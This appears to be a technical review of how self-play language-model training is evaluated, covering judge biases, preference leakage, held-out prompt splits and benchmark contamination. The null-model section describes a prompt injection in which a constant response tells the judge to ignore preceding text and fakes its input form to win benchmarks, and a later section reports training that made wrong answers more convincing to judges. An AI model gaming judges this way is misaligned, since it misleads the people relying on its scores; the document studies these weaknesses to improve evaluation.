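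$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_j - \beta_i}}$$

and reports the resulting win rate against GPT-4-0314. An optional style control adds differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to the formula. Li, Chiang and colleagues tested it by telling Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail. Without style control, the instruction raised the model's score from 44.5% to 53.5%. With style control, the score fell from 41.7% to 39.8%. One line of instruction was thus worth 9 points on the uncorrected benchmark, slightly more than the 8.5 points that eva gained there with a different model.

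MT-Bench averages GPT-4's ratings from 1 to 10, without comparing the model to an opponent. On this scale, many models score too close together to tell apart. Li, Chiang and colleagues compared pairs of models from a set of 20 leading ones and found that the confidence intervals did not overlap for 87.4% of pairs on Arena-Hard, 83.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 22.6% on MT-Bench. A change as small as SPPO's rise from 7.51 to 7.59 on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that the model improved.

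How much improvement a percentage point represents also depends on the starting score. In the experiments by Tsai and colleagues, the Llama model gained about two points more than the Mistral model, but its odds of winning rose by a factor of 1.8, while Mistral's rose by a factor of 3.1 from a much lower start. Comparing gains across base models therefore requires the starting scores as well as the differences.

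### Versions and judges in use in 2026

Most recent papers still use benchmark and judge versions from 2023 and 2024. *S-SPPO* (2026), a self-play paper from June, reports AlpacaEval 2.0 results under two judges, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and uses Arena-Hard v0.1 to match the original SPPO experiments. *ξ-DPO* (2026) uses GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge on AlpacaEval 2.0, and GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench. Tsai and colleagues replaced the AlpacaEval judge with GPT-4o.

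Researchers can compare new results with old ones by using the same judge, but only while the company that owns it still offers it. If they reuse an old benchmark, they also inherit its weaknesses. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. With the same Llama model, three of the methods tied at 6.9 on MT-Bench, although their length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates ranged from 19.6% to 22.7%.

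### The null-model experiment

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the prompt, could top these benchmarks. Text consisting only of praise for its own accuracy and completeness, however, won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0.

Text that imitated the judge's input form did far better. The AlpacaEval judge receives a form with one slot for the instruction and one for each response. The constant response contained a command to ignore the preceding text, then a fake instruction to output nothing, followed by two empty responses. The judge compared these empty responses instead of the real ones. Because they were identical, it tended to choose the first, which carried the null model's label. Zheng and colleagues then used trial and error to find a prefix that strengthened the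 effect, tuning it on UltraFeedback prompts rather than the benchmarks' own.

| Benchmark | Constant response | With tuned prefix | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | 76.8 | 86.5 | 57.5 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | 67.2 | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench, first turn (1–10) | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The constant response had a plain win rate of 76.9% on AlpacaEval. Length control made this result worse, raising the win rate by almost ten points because the response was short.

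There is no clear public record of a repair to the judges' input forms. Length and style corrections address a different weakness, and papers in 2026 still report AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard v0.1. Reading a handful of responses is enough to rule out this trick, and the experiment doesn't imply that a self-play model has learned it. Tsai and colleagues cite the experiment only to caution that their own best score, 70.18% against GPT-4-0613, is evidence of what one judge prefers and not of quality in general.

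### Length, formatting and tone

Ordinary training is more likely to exploit a judge model's bias towards long, neatly formatted or confident responses. Yu and colleagues measured how well models resist these biases. They annotated 150 samples from the RubricBench dataset, 50 for each bias, and tested seven general language models and two reward models. Each model judged the samples with and without a rubric, a written list of criteria. The table shows the average results across all nine models.

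| Bias | Accuracy without a rubric | Range | Accuracy with a rubric | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.48 | 0.24–0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66–0.82 |
| Formatting | 0.42 | 0.28–0.52 | 0.70 | 0.50–0.82 |
| Tone | 0.51 | 0.48–0.62 | 0.78 | 0.66–0.94 |

Guessing between two responses would give about 0.5, so without a rubric these judges did no better than chance on average. Newer models were not reliably better, and GPT-5.1 averaged 0.54 over the three biases. With a rubric, the two reward models rose only to 0.65, lower than every general model except GPT-4o-mini, which reached 0.64. Their low accuracy matters because self-play methods use reward models to choose the training pairs. But the samples are deliberately difficult, so these figures overstate how often a judge errs on typical prompts. Each bias has 50 samples, so one verdict changes a model's accuracy on that bias by two percentage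 points.

### When the reward model and the judge share a bias

A fixed set of responses can contain some that happen to suit a judge's bias. Self-play is worse in this respect, because each round selects responses that a reward model likes and trains the model to write more of them. A simple model shows how this affects the win rate. Suppose a response has quality $Q$ and some surface feature $S$, such as a confident tone. The reward model and the judge score it as

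$$R = Q + aS, \qquad J = Q + bS$$

Training raises $R$. If $S$ is easier to change than quality $Q$, much of the rise will come from $S$. The judge's score then rises by $b$ for each unit of $S$, even if $Q$ stays the same, so the win rate is misleading whenever $a$ and $b$ have the same sign. If $b = 0$ and $Q$ stays the same, the judge's score does not rise.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) compared a judge's acceptance rate with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths problems with known answers. Qwen3-4B wrote answers, judged them without seeing the correct ones, and was then trained with DPO to prefer those it had accepted. Over two rounds, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with the same algorithm and data, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's acceptance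 rate did not inflate.

Training made the wrong answers more convincing, including to other models. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before self-play (%) | After self-play (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65 | 91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 92 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 44 | 55 |

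These figures come from the mildest of three runs. Across all three, the unanimous panel's average rate rose from 44% to 65%. The wrong answers that passed were shorter after training, so a length correction would not have caught them.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without step-by-step reasoning. The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, and it was much smaller, at 9 to 12 points, when the model could reason and its accuracy was 76% to 88%. There was no inflation on TruthfulQA. Open-ended requests have no accuracy figure to set such a limit, so it is hard to say how vulnerable chat benchmarks are to inflation. SPPO and eva also use a separate reward model and a different judge, which is safer than a model judging itself, but the results for Llama and Gemma suggest that this protection is only partial.

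### Preference leakage and self-preference

A judge may also favour a model because the two learned from related sources. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. Two of these "students" then competed on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, with their teachers as judges. For teachers $A$ and $B$, the leakage score is

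$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{AA} - \bar{W}_A}{\bar{W}_A} + \frac{W_{BB} - \bar{W}_B}{\bar{W}_B}\right)$$

where $W_{AA}$ is the win rate that judge $A$ gives its own student and $\bar{W}_A$ is the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%.

With Mistral students, the leakage score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern. Every large score came from a pair that included Gemini, so leakage is common but depends on which models are compared.

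Li, Sun and colleagues used the GPT-4o and Gemini pair to vary the training method and the judge's relationship to the teacher. The leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the teacher's series, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o's student, and to 2.8% when the judge came from an older series. Replacing supervised fine-tuning with DPO reduced the original 23.6% to 5.2%. In the DPO version the student wrote both responses and the teacher only chose between them, which is close to what a reward model does in SPPO and eva. The 5.2% figure is therefore the better guide to those methods, although it comes from a single round and leakage might build up over several. SPIN is closer to the fine-tuning case because it trains on answers that OpenAI models wrote. The main DNO runs by Tsai and colleagues are exposed to leakage through both the teacher's answers and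 its ratings, because GPT-4o was teacher, rater and judge.

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' responses, so self-recognition is an unlikely explanation. A small classifier could tell which teacher a student had learned from 82.4% of the time, however, so the responses did carry traces of it. Rewriting responses to remove stylistic traits roughly halved the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%. (The starting figure differs because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available and Gemini 2.0 took its place as judge.)

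Judges may also favour their own writing. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* had too little data to settle the question. Li, Chiang and colleagues later found that GPT-4 Turbo ranked GPT models slightly higher than human voters did, and Claude models lower. Dubois and colleagues compared three judges on five models and got the same ranking from each, but the gaps varied widely. Mistral Large led GPT-4-0613 by 2.5 points under GPT-4 Turbo, by 7.7 under Claude 3 Opus and by 11.2 under Mistral Large itself. Changing the judge may therefore change the size of a model's measured lead even when the ranking stays the same.

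### Preferences that run in circles

A score against one opponent is enough to rank models only if the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning free of the cycles that SPPO was designed to handle. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using 20 models and the AlpacaEval instructions. For groups of three models, they measured the share of instructions on which the judge's preferences were non-transitive. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the share was 4.0% when the models differed clearly in ability and 8.5% when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 21% to 23% in every group.

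When win rates were averaged over all instructions, the 20 models no longer beat one another in circles, but the win rates were still not fully consistent. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o but beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. Such small discrepancies were enough to change the rankings. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the fixed opponent, only 20% of models kept the same rank throughout. As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo was least consistent when comparing models of similar ability, such as the successive versions of one model that self-play papers often compare.

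### How well the remedies work

Adding a judge from an unrelated family reduces leakage if the new judge is good. On Arena-Hard, Li, Chiang and colleagues measured how closely each judge's ranking matched that of human voters. The correlation was 93.2% for GPT-4 Turbo and 95.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and combining the two raised it to 96.5%. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B reached only 77.0% and 70.5%. Agreement between judges is not enough on its own, since a unanimous panel from three families still accepted most of the wrong answers in Zhou's results. A new judge may also need its own length correction, because *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the bias towards long responses varies between model families.

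Showing the judge each pair of responses in both orders counters position bias, the tendency to favour a response because it comes first or second. This is simple but doubles the number of judge calls. Arena-Hard already does it, while AlpacaEval only randomises the order. Xu and colleagues found that using both orders reduced GPT-4 Turbo's inconsistent preferences by 17% to 44% compared with random order, but did not help GPT-3.5 Turbo. Better instructions for the judge did little to reduce inconsistency. A checklist helped slightly, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made inconsistency more common.

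Comparing models with several opponents makes their ranking less dependent on any one opponent. When Xu and colleagues had all 20 models play one another and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results, the length-controlled ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena rose slightly, from 95.0% to 96.4%. For a self-play paper, the most useful extra opponent is the comparison model itself, because a direct contest does not depend on how either model performs against GPT-4.

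Comparing only responses of similar length avoids the assumptions of a regression but discards data, and few pairs may remain if training lengthens nearly every response. Dubois and colleagues tested a related approach that calculates the win rate separately for prompts where the model's response is longer and prompts where it is shorter. It was less sensitive to verbosity than the plain win rate but more sensitive than the regression. It was also easy to manipulate. Cutting weak responses to a few characters raised a model's score by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 under the regression.

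Rubrics helped all nine models that Yu and colleagues tested, but about a quarter of verdicts were still wrong. A rubric is also no longer an independent check if the reward model used it during training. For questions with one correct answer, Zhou found that a stronger remedy is to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one under review. The judge then accepted 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the answer. The method does not carry over to most chat prompts, such as requests for travel advice, because they have no single correct answer.

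Human ratings are the only one of these checks that does not rely on another language model. Li, Sun and colleagues used existing human verdicts to show that GPT-4 wrongly favoured a related student 17.8 points more often than it wrongly favoured the student's rival. Prompting the judge differently and paraphrasing the responses did not reduce this gap, but calibrating the scores on a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3 points. The human sample should include responses from the models under comparison, because a judge that does well on individual responses can still rank models wrongly, according to earlier work cited in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026).

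### A worked example with two judges

In this example, methods A and B start from the same base model, and the two trained models answer the same 500 prompts. Judge 1 is from the same family as the reward model used in method A, and Judge 2 is from an unrelated family. Each judge is given every pair of answers in both orders. The figures are invented and don't include chance variation.

| Prompts | Number | Judge 1 prefers A | Judge 2 prefers A |
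|---|---|---|---|
| A's response is clearly longer | 300 | 186 (62%) | 138 (46%) |
| The responses are of similar length | 200 | 94 (47%) | 92 (46%) |
| All | 500 | 280 (56%) | 230 (46%) |

A wins under Judge 1 and B wins under Judge 2. Almost all of the disagreements occur where A's response is longer, which could mean that Judge 1 is biased towards length or that Judge 2 gives too little credit for useful detail. The verdicts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

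Human raters can settle the 94 prompts on which the two judges disagree. The raters prefer A on 38 of these, and both judges prefer A on another 208. If the judges are right wherever they agree, A wins 246 of 500 prompts, or 49%, and the methods are about equal.

The raters then check 100 prompts on which the judges agree, 50 where both chose A and 50 where both chose B. They overturn 15 of the verdicts for A but only 5 of those for B. At these rates, A would have about 165 wins instead of 208 across all 406 prompts on which the judges agree. Adding the 38 gives A 203 wins, or 41%. Method B won by a wider margin than either judge's verdicts indicated, because the judges shared a bias towards A's responses that comparing their verdicts could not detect.

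## Tests on held-out prompts

Even with a perfect judge, a test measures gains only on the prompts it contains. If those prompts closely resemble the training prompts, a model can improve on them and on little else. Researchers therefore test on held-out prompts, which they keep apart from everything used to train the model, evolve prompts or choose settings. How strongly a gain on held-out prompts supports a claim of generalisation depends on how they differ from the training prompts.

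### Six ways to hold prompts out

The table runs roughly from the weakest split to the strongest.

| Split by | Example | What a gain on the held-out prompts shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Hold out every tenth UltraFeedback prompt | The model did more than memorise its training prompts |
| Source | Train on UltraFeedback, test on Arena-Hard | The gain does not depend on one dataset's style and mix of requests |
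| Topic | Train on code, test on mathematics | The gain extends to subjects absent from training |
| Difficulty | Train on easy puzzles, test on hard ones | The model learned something that also works on harder problems |
| Date of writing | Test on prompts newer than all the training data | The model cannot have seen the test prompts before |
| User population | Train on programmers' prompts, test on nurses' | The gain reaches people whose requests played no part in training |

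The order is only a rule of thumb. A split between algebra and geometry is a weak topic split, and new prompts can closely resemble old ones. It is often best to combine splits, for example by testing on recent prompts about an unfamiliar topic.

SPPO and eva both trained on UltraFeedback prompts and were tested on chat prompts from other sources, so their chat results come from source splits. The UltraFeedback prompts that Wu and colleagues used to choose settings could not also serve as an independent final test. A split by user population requires knowing who wrote each prompt. Arena-Hard is of limited use for this kind of split because all its prompts come from people who chose to visit Chatbot Arena.

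*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) uses a topic split. It trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on coding tasks that the models set themselves, then tested them on mathematics. A group of four creators and four solvers averaged 38.2% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.1% for a single model that played both roles. The group led by less than two points on two standard coding benchmarks, but on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming contest problems, it scored 27.0% against 17.3%. LiveCodeBench counts as a date split only for problems newer than the base model's training data. Each member of the group received as much compute as the single model, so the group used more in total.

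### How prompt evolution can undo a split

Prompt evolution keeps changing the training set, so a researcher can't rely on a single split of the prompts as they could with a fixed set. Ye and colleagues had a Gemini model rate the complexity of eva's prompts on a five-point scale. The average rose from 2.90 for the original UltraFeedback prompts to 3.84 after one round and 3.98 after three. Held-out prompts that were initially harder than any training prompt may therefore lose that distinction as training continues.

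The rewriting instructions can also undo other splits. Ye and colleagues list one that moves a prompt to a completely different topic, another that combines it with a different field, and a third that rewrites it as if another kind of user had written it. Only a split by date avoids this problem, and only if the rewriting model is also older than the test prompts.

Training prompts can also become easier. In the single-model run by Creus Castanyer and colleagues, the model increasingly set itself problems it could already solve, and its success rate levelled off within 200 steps.

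Rewritten prompts may also come to resemble test items, though not always. *From Amateur to Master* (2025) compared generated training items in five subjects with benchmark questions, and its published shares work out to 25 close matches among 20,685 items. But even a small share of the training data can match many test questions. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a similar check removed only about 0.09% of the training samples, yet these matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks.

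### Splitting before evolution

To guard against these risks, researchers need to split the prompts into training and test sets before rewriting any of them, and compare every evolved prompt with the test set before training on it. A practical procedure has six steps.

1. Group starting prompts that ask for nearly the same thing into families. Assign each whole family to training, to development (for choosing settings) or to the test.
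2. Keep the test prompts away from the creator and from anyone who chooses settings.
3. Record the parent of every evolved prompt and the instruction that produced it.
4. Compare every evolved prompt with every test prompt. *Optimsyn* (2026) describes three useful comparisons: identical passages, shared runs of five words, and similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.
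5. Have a language model examine the closest pairs, as in the Nemotron check. Remove any match from training, and do not rewrite it further.
6. If the split is by topic, difficulty or user population, also remove evolved prompts that have crossed the boundary. Publish the number removed at each step.

Comparing words alone is not enough to show that test prompts are held out, because it can miss paraphrases. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) used a filter for shared runs of 13 words and acknowledges that this does not rule out paraphrases. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that standard filters removed few of the duplicates that restated test items in different words.

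An example from Ye and colleagues, a programming request and four rewrites of it, shows why. Suppose the original request is in the training set and the test set contains an invented prompt asking for a Java program to coordinate microservices, the small programs that make up a larger online service.

| Prompt | What it asks for | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | Pseudocode, interfaces and C# code for a distributed transaction manager | Train |
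| Rewrite 1 | Much the same for a "transaction coordinator", with comments in the code | Train |
| Rewrite 2 | The same, with unit tests | Train |
| Rewrite 3 | Almost the same as rewrite 2, in other words | Train |
| Rewrite 4 | A flowchart and Java code for an engine that manages microservices | Remove |

Rewrite 4 has to be removed because it is now close to the test prompt, even though the starting prompt was not. Splitting the prompts before evolution would not have detected this overlap without the comparison in step 4.

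The first three rewrites show the danger of splitting too late. If a researcher held out a random fifth of all prompts after evolution, this family of five would have a 67% chance of ending up on both sides of the split. The model might then train on rewrite 2 and be tested on rewrite 3. A word filter would not link the rewrites to the starting prompt, because none of them shares more than four consecutive words with it.

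Ye and colleagues label this example as coming from AlpacaEval, one of their test sets, although they trained on UltraFeedback. The example probably only illustrates rewriting. But if such a family of rewrites was used in training, the model would have been trained on an AlpacaEval question in several wordings.

### Training on easy puzzles and testing on hard ones

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) used Knights-and-Knaves logic puzzles to test a split by difficulty. In these puzzles, each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out from their statements who is lying. Every puzzle has a single correct solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

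In the basic method, the model writes eight solutions to each puzzle and judges each solution 16 times. A solution counts as correct if at least 60% of its verdicts are "correct", and as incorrect if at least 60% are "incorrect". The procedure drops the rest, pairs correct solutions with incorrect ones, and trains the model on the pairs with DPO. For comparison, Qi and colleagues ran the same procedure with the known answers in place of the model's verdicts.

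The table shows the percentage of puzzles that Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with four billion parameters, solved completely.

| Source of labels | People per training puzzle | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| Model, one round | 2–3 | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Model, one round with revision | 2–3 | 75.8 | 46.4 | 17.1 | 42.2 |
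| Model, three rounds | 2–3 | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Known answers, one round | 2–3 | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| Model, then known answers | 2–3 | 82.4 | 58.6 | 30.2 | 53.2 |
| Model, two rounds | 2–3, then 4–5 | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| Known answers, two rounds | 2–3, then 4–5 | 84.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |

The gain extended to harder puzzles. After one round of training on puzzles with two or three people, accuracy on puzzles with six to eight people rose from 10.3% to 17.5%. On puzzles with four or more people, training on the model's own labels produced about two thirds of the gain from training on known answers, compared with 54% on the sizes used in training. Self-generated labels were therefore worse than known answers at every level, but their relative disadvantage was no greater on the unfamiliar puzzles.

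Qi and colleagues emphasise the gap between 53.3% with correct labels and 40.7% to 44.8% with the model's own labels. Part of that gap comes from the choice of puzzles, because the 53.3% run also trained on puzzles with four or five people. The gap is 5.9 points for one round on the smallest puzzles and 8.5 points for two rounds on both sets. The 44.1% and 44.8% results may also be slightly too high, because each is the best result from four thresholds for accepting a label, all scored on the test puzzles.

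Training seems mostly to have made the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find. Over three rounds, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%.

The benefit varied greatly between models. In the revision method, the model criticises and rewrites its solutions, and the method forms a pair when the model judges that a rewrite has turned a wrong solution into a correct one. All the models below trained only on puzzles with two or three people, and the figures are average accuracy in percent.

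| Base model | Before training | Own labels | Own labels with revision | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 30.6 |

With revision, the largest Gemma model came within a point of its result with known answers. Known answers also added less for that model, 6.1 points compared with 15.6 for the 4B model. Size alone does not explain the pattern, because the Qwen model is larger than Gemma 3 4B but gained only about a sixth of what it could gain from known answers. A model's ability to recognise a correct solution probably matters more. In a sample of 50 correct solutions, the 4B Gemma model accepted 26 before training and the 1B model only 16.

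For other reasoning tests, Qi and colleagues trained separate models on 20,000 samples from OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning problems, so the results do not show whether practice on puzzles helps with mathematics. Gemma 3 4B gained 1.6 points on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and 2.9 on word problems with tables, but lost 0.2 on GSM8K. Qwen2.5 7B gained 0.4 to 2.5 points on the mathematics tests and lost 0.5 on Knights and Knaves. Qi and colleagues suspect the models could not reliably judge solutions to open-ended problems, but they could not separate this from the effect of changing the prompts.

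### Difficulty and variety of the training prompts

The choice of training prompts can also change the gain on the same test. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured a prompt's difficulty by the average reward of ten responses from the model, where a lower average means a harder prompt. They trained models with DPO on the hardest quarter of UltraFeedback, and separately on random samples of the same size from the other prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 in percent.

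| Base model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

The advantage of easier prompts nearly disappeared for Llama. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Llama's greater ability, which is plausible but hard to establish with three models.

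On AlpacaEval, training on only the easiest 30% of prompts beat training on all of them by 4.5 points for Tulu and 2.2 for Mistral. However, Xiao and colleagues compared several cut-offs on AlpacaEval and found that 30% scored highest, so AlpacaEval is not a held-out test of that choice. On Arena-Hard, the advantage was smaller, at 1.3 points for Tulu and 1.9 for Mistral.

The eva method improved a model while making its prompts more complex. This need not conflict with these results, because eva selects prompts with a wide gap between good and bad responses, not prompts with low rewards. When Ye and colleagues selected by average reward instead, favouring high-reward prompts gave 58.5% on Arena-Hard and favouring low-reward ones gave 56.7%. The difference is small and comes from single runs, but it agrees with the results from Xiao and colleagues.

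Difficulty also depends partly on the model. Xiao and colleagues compared the hardest quarter of prompts for each of two models, about 15,000 prompts per model, and found just over 9,000 in common. A split by difficulty therefore works best with a measure that is the same for every model, such as the number of people in a puzzle.

The starting prompts also affect how varied the queries are. Yu and colleagues used a pool of 175 starting prompts with a Vendi score of 20.0. Rewriting the prompts one at a time kept the queries' variety close to that of the pool, but the high score depended on how the pool was used. All four methods they compared produced queries closer to the pool than queries written without starting prompts. A random split of the same pool is therefore likely to give a more favourable result than prompts from another source. Yu and colleagues did not train a model on the queries,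 so their comparison does not show whether greater variety produces a larger gain.

### Rewording each held-out prompt

A gain that depends on the exact wording of the test prompts is of little use, since people phrase the same request in many ways. There is little direct evidence on whether gains from self-play methods hold when prompts are reworded. Yu and colleagues propose flagging answers that change when a prompt is slightly reworded, but they do not test the idea.

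The closest evidence comes from eva's results on GSM-Plus, which alters GSM8K questions by rewording them, changing numbers or adding distracting details. The base model scored 24.6% on GSM8K and 18.6% on GSM-Plus, a drop of 6.0 points. After DPO and a round of eva, the drop was 6.3 points, so training apparently left the model about as sensitive to such changes as before. However, the doubts about eva's GSM8K scores apply here too, and GSM-Plus changes more than wording.

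A more direct test would use four rewordings of each held-out prompt, written by people or by a model unrelated to the creator. Someone should check that each rewording keeps the original meaning. The trained model and the comparison model then answer every version, and a judge compares their responses. Both models should also answer the original wording four times, because verdicts can change between samples for the same prompt.

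In this invented example, half of the 200 held-out prompts closely resemble training prompts, but the filter missed them. The figures are the trained model's win rates against the comparison model, so 50% means no difference.

| Held-out prompts | Original wording | Rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Close relative in training | 66% | 52% |
| No close relative | 54% | 56% |
| All | 60% | 54% |

Rewording the prompts reduces the overall lead from ten points to four. The whole drop comes from prompts that closely resemble training prompts, which suggests that the model had learned responses to particular wordings. On the other prompts, the lead is smaller but rewording does not reduce it, so they give the better estimate of the gain on new requests.

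## Checks for benchmark contamination

In the rewording example, the filter missed training prompts that closely resembled test prompts. Published benchmarks carry the same risk, because their questions have often been online for years before a model's training begins. A benchmark is contaminated when its test items, or close variants of them, appear in any of a model's training data. The model can then answer some questions from memory, so its score overstates how well it would do on new ones.

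### How test items reach a self-play method

| Route | Example | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The base model's pretraining | A web page with a benchmark's questions and solutions is in the training text | Usually only the base model's developer |
| The starting prompts | A prompt dataset includes questions from a benchmark | Anyone with the dataset |
| The creator's memory | The creator writes a "new" problem that it remembers from a benchmark | The researchers, if they keep every generated prompt |
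| Paraphrased test sets | Someone rewrites benchmark questions to make training data | Anyone with the dataset, though simple filters miss most cases |

Researchers can also overfit a method to a benchmark without training on any of its items, by using the scores to choose between checkpoints or settings. Searching the training data will not reveal this, because it is not contamination. If five checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent chance error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the five scores will be too high by 1.7 points on average. With 20 such checkpoints, the average excess would be 2.8 points.

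Developers routinely use benchmark results to make training decisions. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) report that they discarded the last stage of one training schedule because it brought no clear benchmark improvement.

### TruthfulQA questions in UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback, which supplied the prompts for SPPO and eva, is known to be contaminated. Its roughly 64,000 prompts come from several older datasets, including TruthfulQA, one of the six tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In the Hugging Face discussion *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, natolambert warned that models trained on the dataset, such as Zephyr-7b-beta, probably get an unrealistic boost. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, YodelJudo names a cleaned version from Allen AI and another from Argilla.

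The effect on SPPO and eva may be small, even if they used the uncleaned version. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on half the questions from six benchmarks. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned from a stronger model's answers to these questions, its average score was 8.8 points higher than after the same training without the questions. When models instead wrote their own answers and received rewards for them, adding the test questions made no consistent difference. The change ranged from −2.7 to +2.2 points across four comparisons, although these runs were short.

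SPPO and eva resemble the reward-based case, because they train on the model's own responses and their reward models do not have the correct answers. SPIN trains on reference answers, so test items in its data would probably distort its results more. The published results fit this only loosely, because TruthfulQA accounted for more than half of the leaderboard gain for SPPO's Llama model. That gain could be real, but contaminated questions are poor evidence for it.

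### Reworded test questions

Test questions can also get into training data as paraphrases. In July 2026 Droste and colleagues disclosed that their model, Soofi S, had been trained on reworded questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They had built a dataset by paraphrasing the training portions of 25 benchmarks in English and German. GPQA has no training portion, but its whole test set carries the default label "train", and their software selected data by label. Users who inspected the published dataset found the error shortly after its release.

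The model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the test, rose from 32.3% to 43.4% during the later part of pretraining. The rise was gradual, and the score on HumanEval, a coding test, rose by 18.3 points over the same period, so the GPQA curve did not look suspicious. Without a clean run for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 11.1 points came from contamination. Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores and also found the same labelling error for three other benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, for which they had reported no results.

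They now check each dataset against a list of genuine training splits and screen the final data for word sequences that also appear in their tests. The list would have prevented the GPQA error, but the word screen probably would have missed it because the questions had been reworded.

*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a typical word screen, which takes about 20 eight-word phrases from each benchmark item and removes any training sample that contains at least half of them.

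*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* measures how many reworded benchmark items such filters miss, using duplicates found in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. A 13-word filter like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 removed 6.1% of the duplicates of CodeForces programming contest problems and 0.1% of the duplicates of tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

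Comparing embeddings finds many more rewordings, but it also finds texts that are only about the same subject. Even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8 out of 1, only 60% to 85% were true duplicates. The true duplicate is also often not the closest match. Only 28.4% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, while 75.9% had one among the closest 100. A person or a language model therefore has to read many candidates for each test item. For mathematics and knowledge tests, *Rufus-Air* retrieved candidates by embedding and checked the closest ones by hand.

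Neither kind of comparison works on the base model's pretraining data unless its developer has published it.

### Completion tests

A completion test checks whether a model has memorised benchmark problems, and it does not require access to the training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in several mathematics benchmarks and counted how often the models reproduced the remaining 40% word for word. The table shows the percentage of exact completions.

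| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.60 | 21.20 | 3.80 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.17 | 33.73 | 0.00 |
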